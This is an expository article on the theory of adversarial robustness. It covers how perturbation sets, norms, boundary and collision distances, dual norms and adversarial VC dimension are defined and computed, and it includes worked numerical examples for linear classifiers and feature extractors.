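# Symmetric convex perturbation sets in adversarial robustness, and when the smallest perturbation can be computed efficiently

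## Adversarial perturbations and the two smallest-perturbation problems

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) also uses. A classifier (a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list) labels the photograph correctly. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see, and the classifier labels it incorrectly. The change is the adversarial perturbation. Much of the theory of adversarial robustness is about how small such a perturbation can be and how much computation it takes to find the smallest one.

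Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Some of their experiments used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One small network misread only 1.64% of the test digits, but perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel made it misread every digit in its training set. Random noise does much less damage. Accuracy was still 51% under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable.

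In the same experiments, a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels per label and picks the label with the largest sum, failed completely at a distortion of 0.062. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that people often took the results for a flaw specific to deep networks, although linear classifiers have it too.

### Why a set stands in for "small change"

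Nobody has a formula for "a change that a person would not notice", so a claim such as "no small change fools this model" has no definite meaning, and no computer can check it. Researchers therefore specify the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for an input x. This set is called the neighbourhood of x, written N(x). In general, *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) requires only that N(x) be non-empty.

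Usually the neighbourhood also depends on a number ε, the attacker's budget, which sets its size:

N(x) = x + εB.

Here B is a fixed set of perturbations. Multiplying B by the budget ε scales it, and adding x centers the scaled set on the input. A larger ε makes the attacker stronger.

All this assumes that the right answer is the same throughout the neighbourhood. Szegedy and colleagues defended this assumption for pictures by arguing that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. The assumption gets weaker as ε grows, and with a large enough budget the attacker can turn a 3 into an 8. The set can also exclude changes that people barely notice, such as sliding a picture sideways by one pixel, which can change a great many pixel values. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), an early work on guaranteed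 robustness, acknowledges that the sets people really want robustness to are "likely highly non-convex". Researchers still use the simple sets, largely because computing with them is feasible.

### Measuring a perturbation

The most common B is the unit ball of an lp norm, that is, the set of all perturbations whose lp norm is at most 1. A norm is a way of measuring the length of a vector. For a perturbation δ with coordinates δ₁, …, δ_d (one for each pixel, say) and a number p ≥ 1, the lp norm is

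‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

Most of the literature uses three values of p. The perturbation δ = (3, −4) raises one coordinate by 3 and lowers another by 4.

- For p = 1, add the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = 3 + 4 = 7.
- For p = 2, take the ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5.
- For p = ∞, the limit of the formula as p grows, take the largest single change: ‖δ‖_∞ = 4.

With a budget of 4.5, the attacker may use this perturbation under the l∞ norm but not under the l2 or l1 norm. In the plane, the l∞ ball is a square, the l2 ball is a disc, and the l1 ball is a square rotated by 45 degrees.

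The norms differ much more in high dimension. Changing a single MNIST pixel from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation whose l∞, l2 and l1 norms all equal 1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an l∞ norm of 0.1, an l2 norm of 2.8 and an l1 norm of 78.4. (The distortion of 0.058 per pixel that Szegedy and colleagues reported corresponds to an l2 norm of about 1.6.) An l∞ budget therefore suits an attacker who makes many tiny changes, whereas an l1 budget limits the total size of those changes. A claim such as "robust up to 0.1" has no definite meaning unless the norm is specified. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, accordingly counts both the norm and the radius as part of what "robust" means.

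### The boundary distance

Two different problems go by the name of finding the smallest perturbation. The older one concerns a finished classifier h and a single input x. The boundary distance of x is the smallest budget at which the attacker can get another label out of h:

min ε subject to δ ∈ εB, h(x + δ) ≠ h(x).

The name comes from picturing input space as a map, with a region for each label and a decision boundary wherever two regions meet. Szegedy and colleagues posed a version with a chosen target label, minimising the l2 norm of the perturbation subject to the classifier giving that label and every pixel staying between 0 and 1. They called the exact computation hard in general and used an approximate search instead.

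Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, study attacks that look for the smallest perturbation leading to any wrong label. They point out that each attack returns only an upper bound on the true minimum. If an attack succeeds with budget 2, the boundary distance is at most 2. If it fails, either the model is robust or the attack is weak, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

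Boundary distances are mainly used to test models. For each ε, an evaluator plots the fraction of test inputs that the model labels correctly and whose boundary distance exceeds ε. Comparing models at a single ε can be misleading. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the reference value of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, 17 defences on the CIFAR-10 image collection shifted by at least five places under the l2 norm.

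Much other work fixes the budget beforehand and looks for any misclassified input within it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) frames the task this way, searching for the permitted perturbation that most increases the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a medical-imaging study, fixes a bound for the usual reason that the exact minimum is hard to find for modern deep networks. The two problems are closely related in principle, because a method that could decide exactly whether an attack exists for any fixed ε could also approximate the minimum by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

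### The collision distance

The newer problem concerns two inputs and only the first part of a model. Many models consist of a feature extractor f, which turns the input into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier g, which turns the features into a label. Developers often train f once, freeze it, and train new classifiers on top of it for new tasks. Each of these classifiers depends on the input x only through f(x).

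Let u and v be inputs of different classes, say a 3 and an 8. Suppose an attacker can perturb both of them so that their features become identical. Then g must treat them identically, and it cannot be right about both. Such a pair of perturbations is a collision, and the collision distance of u and v is the smallest budget that allows one:

min ε subject to δ ∈ εB, δ′ ∈ εB, f(u + δ) = f(v + δ′).

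*A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) introduced this quantity as the "induced distance". Both perturbations have to fit within the same budget, so the budget needed for a collision is the size of the larger one.

A small example shows how the two distances differ. Let u = (0, 0) and v = (6, −8), and measure perturbations in the l2 norm. If f is the identity, a collision requires moving both points to the same place. The best meeting point is the midpoint (3, −4), which is 5 from each, so the collision distance is 5. Now let f keep only the first coordinate. The attacker can move u to (3, 0) and v to (3, −8), and the collision distance falls to 3 because the second coordinates no longer have to match.

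A classifier on top of those features could assign the label of u when the first coordinate is below 2 and the label of v otherwise. The boundary distance of u is then 2 and that of v is 4. If the threshold moves from 2 to 1, the distances become 1 and 5. The collision distance is 3 in both cases because it does not depend on the threshold. It implies that no threshold can keep both inputs more than 3 away from the boundary.

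The collision distance is therefore useful before any final classifier exists. A developer can compare how easily two feature extractors let inputs of different classes collide, and the distances for many pairs of inputs together give a limit on the performance of every classifier that could be built on an extractor. As with the boundary distance, a search that finds a collision gives an upper bound on the minimum. Finding a collision establishes more than a successful attack on h does, because no later training of g can repair a collision in f.

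### Convex programs and efficient computation

Both problems minimise a quantity subject to constraints. Such optimisation problems vary widely in difficulty, and convexity is the property that most often makes them tractable. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so a disc is convex but a ring is not. A function is convex if the segment between any two points of its graph never falls below the graph. A convex program minimises a convex function over a convex set.

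In a convex program, every local minimum is a global minimum. If the set contained a better point, the segment from the current point to it would lie in the set, and the function would start to fall along that segment, so the current point would not be a local minimum. An algorithm that keeps improving its answer therefore cannot get stuck at a local minimum worse than the global one, which is the standard worry with neural networks.

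The two kinds of convex program that matter most here are linear programs and cone programs. A linear program minimises a weighted sum of the unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. An l∞ budget fits this form because ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε means −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every coordinate. An l2 budget does not, because its boundary is curved, but it does fit a cone program. A cone program also minimises a weighted sum subject to linear equations, but it requires the unknowns to lie in a convex cone, which is a convex set that contains every nonnegative multiple of each of its points. The pairs (ε, δ) with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε form such a cone. When δ has two coordinates, it looks like an ice-cream cone standing on its tip.

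An algorithm is "efficient" in the technical sense if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem. Size includes both the dimension and the number of bits needed to write the data down. If an algorithm takes d³ steps in dimension d, doubling d multiplies the number of steps by eight, whereas if it takes 2^d steps, adding just one dimension doubles them. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the 2^d algorithm would need about 10^236 steps.

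Linear programs can be solved efficiently in this sense. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recalls the classical guarantee that the running time is polynomial in the number of constraints, the dimension and the number of bits in the data. This guarantee dates from Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. Under it, longer numbers could require more arithmetic operations, as well as making each one slower. In November 2026 OpenAI produced a strongly polynomial algorithm, for which the bound on the number of operations does not depend on the number of bits. Kalai (2026) describes this advance, among others, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. For cone programs the definition needs a small adjustment, because the shortest perturbation may have length √2, which no finite string of digits expresses exactly. An algorithm for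 these programs is efficient if it reaches any requested accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of correct digits. Convexity alone does not guarantee efficiency, because some convex sets are very hard to describe or to test for membership.

NP-hard problems are at the other end. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. Given a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or not c", the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but n variables have 2^n assignments. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus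 NP.

NP-hard problems do not necessarily take exponential time. Many researchers assumed that 3-SAT did, until OpenAI proved otherwise in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the new algorithm is faster than exponential but still far slower than polynomial, and that it offers no improvement for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

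Finding adversarial examples can be as hard as 3-SAT, even when the neighbourhood is a simple box. Soltanalian (2026) shows this in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* by turning a list of m clauses into a small network of ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four ReLUs for each clause. Its largest possible output is m/3 if some assignment satisfies every clause, and less if none does. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so an attacker gains nothing from values in between. Anyone who could reliably tell whether some input makes the output reach m/3 could therefore solve 3-SAT.

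The permitted inputs in this construction form a box, which is the l∞ ball of radius ½ around its centre. This set is convex and symmetric, so the difficulty must come from the network. Soltanalian also proves that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, adding small random noise to the weights does not remove this difficulty. The theorem concerns worst-case networks, so it does not establish how hard the problem is for typical trained ones. If the ReLUs are replaced with identity units, the network becomes a linear function. Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that the same kind of check takes polynomial time for such networks.

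## What a scaled, shifted, origin-symmetric convex set is

The box in Soltanalian's construction belongs to a much larger family of neighbourhoods, and most of the theory treats the whole family at once. Bhagoji and colleagues define the collision distance for very general neighbourhoods, but when they turn to computing it they assume that N(x) = x + εB and put four conditions on the set B:

- B is nonempty.
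- B is closed, which means that it contains its own boundary.
- B is convex.
- B is origin-symmetric, which means that it contains −z whenever it contains z.

Every lp ball with p ≥ 1 satisfies all four conditions, as do many other sets, including a few that are not balls of any norm.

### The effect of each condition

Because B is the same for every input, an attacker who may add δ to one photograph may add it to any other.

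The conditions also imply that B contains the zero vector, so the attacker may always leave the input unchanged. To prove this, take any z in B, which is possible because B is nonempty. By symmetry B contains −z, and by convexity it contains the midpoint of z and −z, which is 0.

A larger budget therefore allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If ε < ε′ and z is in B, then εz equals ε′ times the vector (ε/ε′)z, which lies on the segment from 0 to z and so is in B. Without this nesting, it would make little sense to look for "the smallest budget". Nesting can fail when B is not convex. For example, if B is a circle of radius 1 without its interior, which is closed and symmetric, an attacker with budget 2 must move the input by exactly 2 and can't make the change of length 1 that budget 1 allows.

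If the attacker can turn u into v with budget ε, then v − u is in εB. Because B is symmetric about the origin, u − v is also in εB, so the attacker can turn v into u with the same budget.

If B is not closed, a smallest budget may not exist. For example, if B were the interval from −1 to 1 without its endpoints, the attacker could move 0 to 1 with any budget above 1 but not with a budget of exactly 1, so no budget would be the smallest.

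### The gauge, and when it is a norm

The gauge of B measures a vector z by how far B has to grow before it contains z:

‖z‖_B = inf {ε ≥ 0 : z ∈ εB}.

Here inf means the greatest lower bound, and the gauge is infinite if no multiple of B contains z. Let B be the box with −2 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ z₂ ≤ 1. The gauge of (3, −4) is 4, because the box must grow by a factor of 1.5 to be wide enough and by a factor of 4 to be tall enough. The gauge of v − u is the budget an attacker needs to turn u into v.

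A norm is a finite function that is positive except at 0, satisfies ‖λz‖ = |λ|‖z‖ for every number λ, and obeys the triangle inequality ‖z + z′‖ ≤ ‖z‖ + ‖z′‖. Under the four conditions, the gauge is a norm exactly when B is also bounded and absorbing. Absorbing means that every vector lies in some multiple of B. In finite dimensions, a convex symmetric set is absorbing exactly when it contains a ball around 0. If multiples of B contain every coordinate vector, then B contains ±c times each coordinate vector for some c > 0, and by convexity it contains the l1 ball of radius c.

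The proof goes through the properties in turn.

- Finite values: the gauge is finite everywhere exactly when B is absorbing, by definition.
- Scaling: for λ > 0, z is in εB exactly when λz is in λεB, so the gauge of λz is λ times that of z. Symmetry gives z and −z the same gauge, which takes care of negative λ.
- Triangle inequality: let z = sb and z′ = tb′, with b and b′ in B and s, t > 0. Then z + z′ is s + t times a weighted average of b and b′. Convexity puts that average in B, so the gauge of z + z′ is at most s + t. Now let s and t shrink towards the gauges of z and z′.
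- Positivity: if z ≠ 0 has gauge 0, then B contains z/ε for arbitrarily small ε, so B is unbounded. Conversely, an unbounded closed convex set contains a full ray from each of its points, as Kilinç-Karzan and Nemirovski show in their textbook *Mathematical Essentials for Convex Optimization*. If B is unbounded, it therefore contains a ray from 0, and every vector on that ray has gauge 0.

Conversely, the unit ball of any norm satisfies all six conditions, and because B is closed, the vectors with gauge at most 1 are exactly the members of B. Choosing a bounded, absorbing B is therefore equivalent to choosing a norm, and N(x) is the ball of radius ε around x in that norm. The original four conditions are only slightly more general, since they also allow directions in which the attacker cannot move at all or can move without limit.

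### Shapes that pass and shapes that fail

The table shows how the definition applies to seven sets in the plane. For each set, the gauges of (2, −1) and (−2, 1) show whether that change and its reverse count as the same size.

| Shape of B | Points (z₁, z₂) in B | Gauge of (2, −1) | Gauge of (−2, 1) | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | z₁²/4 + z₂² ≤ 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | none |
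| Box with unequal sides | −2 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ z₂ ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Segment | −1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1 and z₂ = 0 | ∞ | ∞ | absorbing |
| Infinite slab | −1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1, any z₂ | 2 | 2 | bounded |
| Triangle | z₁ ≥ −1, z₂ ≥ −1 and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 | 1 | 2 | origin-symmetric |
| At most one changed coordinate | z₁ = 0 or z₂ = 0 | ∞ | ∞ | convex, bounded, absorbing |
| lp "ball" with p = ½ | the lp formula gives at most 1 | 5.83 | 5.83 | convex |

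The ellipse and the box give ordinary norms that are not lp norms. They suit inputs whose coordinates differ in units or reliability. An ellipse can also be tilted, so that changing two coordinates in the same direction gives a smaller norm than changing them by the same amounts in opposite directions.

The segment describes an attacker who cannot change some coordinates. For example, a loan applicant might misstate their income but not a date of birth that the bank has checked. No perturbation budget is large enough to change that date, so the collision distance between two applicants with different dates of birth is infinite if the features include the date, but can be finite if the feature extractor ignores it.

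In the slab, the attacker can set the second coordinate to anything. The gauge of (0, 5) is 0 although the vector is not 0, so the gauge is a seminorm, meaning it has every property of a norm except positivity. A nonzero vector with gauge 0 is also the only case where closedness does not guarantee a smallest budget. Any positive budget allows the change (0, 5), but a budget of 0 does not, because 0 times B contains only the zero vector. Under the four conditions, B can be unbounded only if it contains whole lines through 0, along which the attacker can move freely. Together, these lines form a linear subspace.

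The triangle is not origin-symmetric, even though its centre of gravity is at 0, because (2, −1) is one of its corners and (−2, 1) lies outside it. The attacker can move from u to u + (2, −1) with budget 1 but needs budget 2 to move back. The triangle's gauge still satisfies the triangle inequality, because that part of the proof used only convexity.

The set B of perturbations that change at most a fixed number of coordinates fits the model poorly because it is not convex, although it is a natural way to describe an attacker who alters a few pixels. If only one coordinate may change, B contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, which changes two. Scaling also has no effect, since 5B is the same set as B, so ε is meaningless and the number of coordinates has to serve as the budget. Capping each change at 1 would make B bounded, but it would still not be convex.

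With p = ½, the "ball" is a four-pointed star whose sides curve inwards. It is closed, bounded, symmetric and absorbing, and its scaled copies are nested. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1 under the formula, while their sum has length (1 + 1)² = 4, which breaks the triangle inequality. Non-convex sets like this one usually make the smallest perturbation harder to compute.

### The dual norm and the distance to a hyperplane

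Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x + b and assigns one label when it is positive and the other when it is negative. The boundary between the labels is the hyperplane where the score is 0. How much the attacker can change the score depends on the dual norm of w,

‖w‖∗ = max {w·z : z ∈ B},

which is the largest change in score for one unit of budget. (For an unbounded B the maximum may be infinite.) With budget ε the attacker can raise the score by at most ε‖w‖∗ and, by symmetry, lower it by at most the same amount. The dual of the l2 norm is the l2 norm itself, while the l1 and l∞ norms are dual to each other. In general the lq norm is dual to the lp norm when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

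When B is bounded and absorbing and w ≠ 0, the smallest budget that takes x to the hyperplane is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗.

To derive this, let s be the score of x and suppose s > 0. The attacker needs a perturbation δ with w·δ = −s. A perturbation within budget ε has the form εz with z in B. Since −z is also in B, w·z is at least −‖w‖∗. The score therefore drops by at most ε‖w‖∗, so ε must be at least s/‖w‖∗. To see that this budget is enough, let q be a point that maximizes w·z over z in B. Then −(s/‖w‖∗)q is within the budget by symmetry and lowers the score by exactly s. If s < 0, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

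Take w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1). The score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10.

| Norm for perturbations | Best direction q | Dual norm of w | Distance | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| l∞ | (1, 1) | 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (4/7, −3/7) |
| l1 | (0, 1) | 4 | 2.5 | (2, −1.5) |

The l2 attacker moves at right angles to the boundary, the l∞ attacker changes both coordinates by the same amount, and the l1 attacker changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. The dual norms differ much more in high dimension. If a score sums all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit with weight 1, the dual norm is 784 for an l∞ attacker, 28 for an l2 attacker and 1 for an l1 attacker.

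The dual norm and the distance still make sense for the degenerate sets, the segment and the slab. With the segment, only the first weight counts, so the dual norm of (3, 4) is 3 and the distance is 10/3. With the slab, the dual norm of (3, 4) is infinite and the distance is 0, because the attacker can cross the boundary along the free coordinate without using any budget. The triangle needs separate numbers for raising and lowering the score. Its corners have scores 2, 5 and −7, so one unit of budget can raise the score by up to 5 or lower it by up to 7.

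Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, point out this dependence on sign. They add that if B does not contain 0, the quantity that replaces the dual norm can be negative, and then it is not a norm in any sense. For instance, if B is the interval from 1 to 2 on the number line and w = −1, the largest value of w·z for z in B is −1.

### The number of examples that a robust linear classifier needs

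The four conditions first appeared together in work on data requirements rather than computation. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) studies whether a learner needs more training examples when an attacker will perturb the test inputs. A class of classifiers is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some number of random examples is enough, whatever the data distribution, to get close to the best classifier in the class with high probability.

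The number of examples that suffice depends mainly on the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Halfspace classifiers in the plane, which assign one label to each side of a line, can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways. They can't do this for any four points. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The VC dimension of halfspaces is therefore 3 in the plane, and it is d + 1 in d dimensions.

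With an attacker, a classifier counts as right on an example only if it gives the correct label throughout the neighbourhood. Cullina and colleagues accordingly define the adversarial VC dimension as the largest n for which some n labelled examples allow all 2ⁿ patterns of right and wrong answers. Call it D. They show that a learner gets within η of the best achievable robust error, with probability at least 1 − ρ, from at most

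C (D log(D/η) + log(1/ρ)) / η²

examples, where C is a constant. For halfspaces and a set B that satisfies the four conditions, they find that

D = d + 1 − dim V_B,

where V_B is the largest linear subspace inside B. If B is bounded, V_B contains only 0 and D = d + 1, exactly as without an attacker.

The proof uses the distance formula. We can absorb the budget into B, so that the attacker has budget 1, and rescale each w to have dual norm 1. The signed distance of an example with label y = ±1 is then y(w·x + b), which is linear in the d + 1 numbers (w, b). The lists of signed distances for n examples therefore all lie in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1. The classifier is robustly correct on an example exactly when its signed distance is greater than 1.

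Now suppose n > d + 1. Then some nonzero vector a is perpendicular to the whole subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries sum to at least 0. Consider the pattern that is right where a is positive and wrong elsewhere. If a halfspace produced this pattern, subtracting 1 from each signed distance and taking the dot product with a would give a positive number. But the vector of signed distances has dot product 0 with a, so the result is minus the sum of a's entries, which is at most 0. Therefore no halfspace produces this pattern, and D is at most d + 1.

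Rescaling w requires a positive dual norm, which fails for the segment when w = (0, 1). A second proof in the paper's appendix avoids this requirement by averaging the attacker's perturbations, some of them with a minus sign. Symmetry keeps the negated perturbations in B, and convexity keeps the average in B. The 2019 paper by Bhagoji and colleagues instead requires B to be absorbing, which makes the dual norm of every nonzero w positive and every gauge finite. In its theorem about Gaussian data, the two classes become indistinguishable when the budget reaches the gauge of the class mean. By 2023, B no longer had to be absorbing, only nonempty.

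Free directions lower D. For the slab in the plane, D is 2, because a line that crosses the free direction is wrong on every example, leaving only thresholds on the first coordinate useful. If B is the whole space, D falls to 1. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) notes that in this extreme case, where the attacker can replace any input with any other, every class is trivially learnable, however large its VC dimension.

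Robustness can require more data even when D is unchanged. Cullina and colleagues cite concurrent work by Schmidt and colleagues, who found that an l∞ attacker raises the number of examples needed for certain Gaussian data by a factor of order √d. The two results are compatible because the bound with d + 1 covers the worst distribution, and particular data can need far fewer examples than that when there is no attacker.

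The result depends on the halfspaces as much as on B. Cullina and colleagues construct a class with VC dimension 1 whose adversarial VC dimension is at least d, using an ordinary l∞ budget of 1. The inputs are the points of the d-dimensional integer grid, and each classifier labels a single point p positive and every other point negative. Their construction uses d examples, all labelled negative, where example i has −1 in coordinate i and 1 elsewhere. If every coordinate of p is 0 or 1, the attacker can move example i onto p exactly when coordinate i of p is 0, so the 2^d choices of p produce all 2^d patterns of right and wrong. This increase is about the largest possible, because *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) proves that neighbourhoods of at most k points raise the VC dimension by a factor of order log k at most. Here k = 3^d, so that factor is at most of order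 d.

For years, the known bounds on the number of examples needed for general classes and arbitrary neighbourhoods were exponential in the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) proves a linear bound. Bagging trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their votes, so the combined classifier may fall outside the original class. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) note in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* that some classes require a learner that goes outside the class. Halfspaces with a B of this kind do not require such a learner. The bound on D implies that, with enough examples, the robust error on the training set is close to the true robust error for every halfspace at once, so the learner can pick the halfspace with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Finding that halfspace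 efficiently is a separate problem.

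## Why two perturbations reduce to one when features are linear

The collision distance involves two perturbations, because the attacker changes both inputs to give them the same features, whereas the distance from one input to a hyperplane involves only one. Bhagoji and colleagues show that when the features are linear, it is enough to look for a single perturbation, which can be found by solving a convex program.

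Their feature extractor is

f(x) = Lx + k,

where the matrix L has one row for each feature and one column for each input coordinate, and k is a fixed vector. The first layer of a neural network has this form if we leave out its nonlinear units. So does a convolutional layer, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in a picture. A batch-normalisation layer has it too once training is over, because all it then does is rescale and shift its inputs.

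As a running example, let L = (1, 2) and k = 0, so that the only feature is x₁ + 2x₂. Let u = (0, 0) and v = (4, 0), whose features are 0 and 4.

### The program with two perturbations

A collision requires L(u + δ) + k = L(v + δ′) + k. The vector k cancels, and rearranging the rest turns the collision distance into

min ε subject to δ ∈ εB, δ′ ∈ εB, L(δ − δ′) = L(v − u).

To see that this is a convex program, put every permitted combination of a budget and a perturbation into one set:

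K = {(ε, δ) : ε ≥ 0 and δ ∈ εB}.

K looks like a stack of copies of B that widen from a single point as the budget grows from 0. Multiplying a member of K by a nonnegative number gives another member, and so does adding two members. The second fact follows from the convexity of B, by the same calculation that gave the triangle inequality for the gauge. K is therefore a convex cone. The problem is to minimize ε, a linear function of the unknowns, over the members of K that satisfy a linear equation, so it is a cone program.

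The argument uses the convexity of B and the linearity of f, but not the symmetry of B. Linearity matters because the average of two solutions of a linear equation is also a solution. For other feature extractors, the average of two collisions may not be a collision. For example, if f(x) = x² on the number line, with u = 1 and v = 3, the attacker can create a collision by moving both inputs to 2, or by leaving v alone and moving u to −3. Averaging these two attacks moves u to −0.5 and v to 2.5, whose squares differ. Networks with ReLU layers have the same problem.

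### Averaging a collision with its mirror image

Suppose that δ and δ′ produce a collision with budget ε. Bhagoji and colleagues replace them with (δ − δ′)/2 and (δ′ − δ)/2. The new pair is also a collision with budget ε, for these reasons:

1. εB contains −δ′, because it contains δ′ and B is origin-symmetric.
2. εB contains (δ − δ′)/2, because this is the midpoint of δ and −δ′ and B is convex.
3. εB contains (δ′ − δ)/2, by symmetry again.
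4. The difference between the two new perturbations is still δ − δ′, so the linear equation still holds.

The new perturbations are exact opposites, δ and −δ. Any budget that allows a collision therefore also allows one with a pair of this form, so an attacker needs to consider only such pairs.

In the example, an attacker could leave v unchanged and move u all the way to v, with δ = (4, 0) and δ′ = 0. The larger perturbation then has size 4 in every lp norm. Averaging gives (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which both have size 2. In general, averaging never increases the size of the larger perturbation, though it often leaves it the same.

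Geometrically, the new pair is the average of the collision (δ, δ′) and its mirror image. Reflecting the plane through the midpoint of u and v swaps the two inputs and turns (δ, δ′) into the collision (−δ′, −δ), which has the same budget when B is symmetric. Averaging over a symmetry is standard in convex optimisation, because the average of two solutions is also a solution, and its objective value is at most the larger of theirs.

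Step 2 fails for sets that are not convex, even symmetric ones. An example is the four-pointed star that the lp formula gives for p = ½. Let f be the identity, u = (0, 0) and v = (1, 1). The perturbations (1, 0) and (0, −1) move u and v to the same point, (1, 0), and each has length 1 under the formula. Averaging gives (½, ½) and its negative, which each have length (√½ + √½)² = 2, twice that of the original perturbations.

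### Both inputs move to the features of their midpoint

With δ′ = −δ, the equation L(δ − δ′) = L(v − u) becomes 2Lδ = L(v − u), and the program shrinks to

min ε subject to δ ∈ εB, Lδ = L(v − u)/2.

Adding Lu to both sides of the equation gives L(u + δ) = L(u + v)/2, and subtracting both sides from Lv gives L(v − δ) = L(u + v)/2. Since L is linear, L(u + v)/2 is the value of L at the midpoint (u + v)/2, so the best attack gives both inputs the features of their midpoint.

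The attacker can move the inputs to any points that have the same feature as the midpoint. In the example, the midpoint (2, 0) has feature 2, as does every point on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. Some points on that line are much closer to u than (2, 0) is. The collision distance is the distance from u to the nearest point on the line, measured by the gauge of B. When u moves to that point, v moves to the point on the line directly opposite it across the midpoint.

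When L has a single row w, the points with the midpoint's feature form a hyperplane, and the formula for the distance to a hyperplane gives the answer for every bounded, absorbing B:

collision distance = |w·(v − u)| / (2‖w‖∗).

For w = (1, 2) the numerator is 4, so the distance is 2 divided by the dual norm.

| Norm for perturbations | Dual norm of (1, 2) | u moves to | v moves to | Collision distance |
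|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | √5 | (0.4, 0.8) | (3.6, −0.8) | 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 |
| l∞ | 3 | (2/3, 2/3) | (10/3, −2/3) | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| l1 | 2 | (0, 1) | (4, −1) | 1 |

If the feature extractor kept both coordinates, the collision distance would be 2 in all three norms, because v − u = (4, 0) has length 4 in each. Keeping only x₁ + 2x₂ helps the l∞ attacker most, because that attacker can change the second coordinate as much as the first without increasing the norm.

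Opposite perturbations also appear in the 2019 paper by Bhagoji and colleagues, in a problem about whole distributions. The two classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and the same covariance, and the classifier sees the full input. They prove that an optimal attack adds one fixed vector z to every example of one class and subtracts it from every example of the other. The best z again comes from a convex program.

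### What the feature extractor discards

Suppose first that L is injective, meaning that different inputs always have different features. Then Lδ = L(v − u)/2 has only one solution, δ = (v − u)/2, and the collision distance is

½‖v − u‖_B,

where ‖·‖_B is the gauge of B. No linear feature extractor can give a larger collision distance, since (v − u)/2 solves the equation for every L.

The same value holds for any injective f, linear or not. The points u + δ and v + δ′ then have the same features only when they are the same point, so f has the same collisions as the identity function. Bhagoji and colleagues note that sigmoid units, which pass each number through an S-shaped curve, therefore create no additional collisions. Neither do leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

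If L is not injective, the solutions of the equation are (v − u)/2 plus any vector that L maps to zero. The collision distance is then

½ min {‖v − u + n‖_B : Ln = 0}.

The attacker may add to v − u any vector that has no effect on the features, and the smallest perturbation is half of the shortest result. In the example, L maps the multiples of (2, −1) to zero. Adding −1.6 times this vector to v − u = (4, 0) gives (0.8, 1.6), the shortest result in the l2 norm. The multiple that gives the shortest result is −4/3 for the l∞ norm, which gives (4/3, 4/3), and −2 for the l1 norm, which gives (0, 2). Half of each result is the perturbation in the table.

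This formula depends on L only through its null space, the set of vectors that L maps to zero. Multiplying every feature by 1,000 pushes the features of u and v much further apart but leaves the collision distance unchanged. Any other invertible linear transformation of the features also leaves it unchanged. A developer who wants to increase the collision distances of a linear layer has to change which directions the layer maps to zero. Adding features can help, because it can shrink the null space but never enlarge it, so it never lowers a collision distance.

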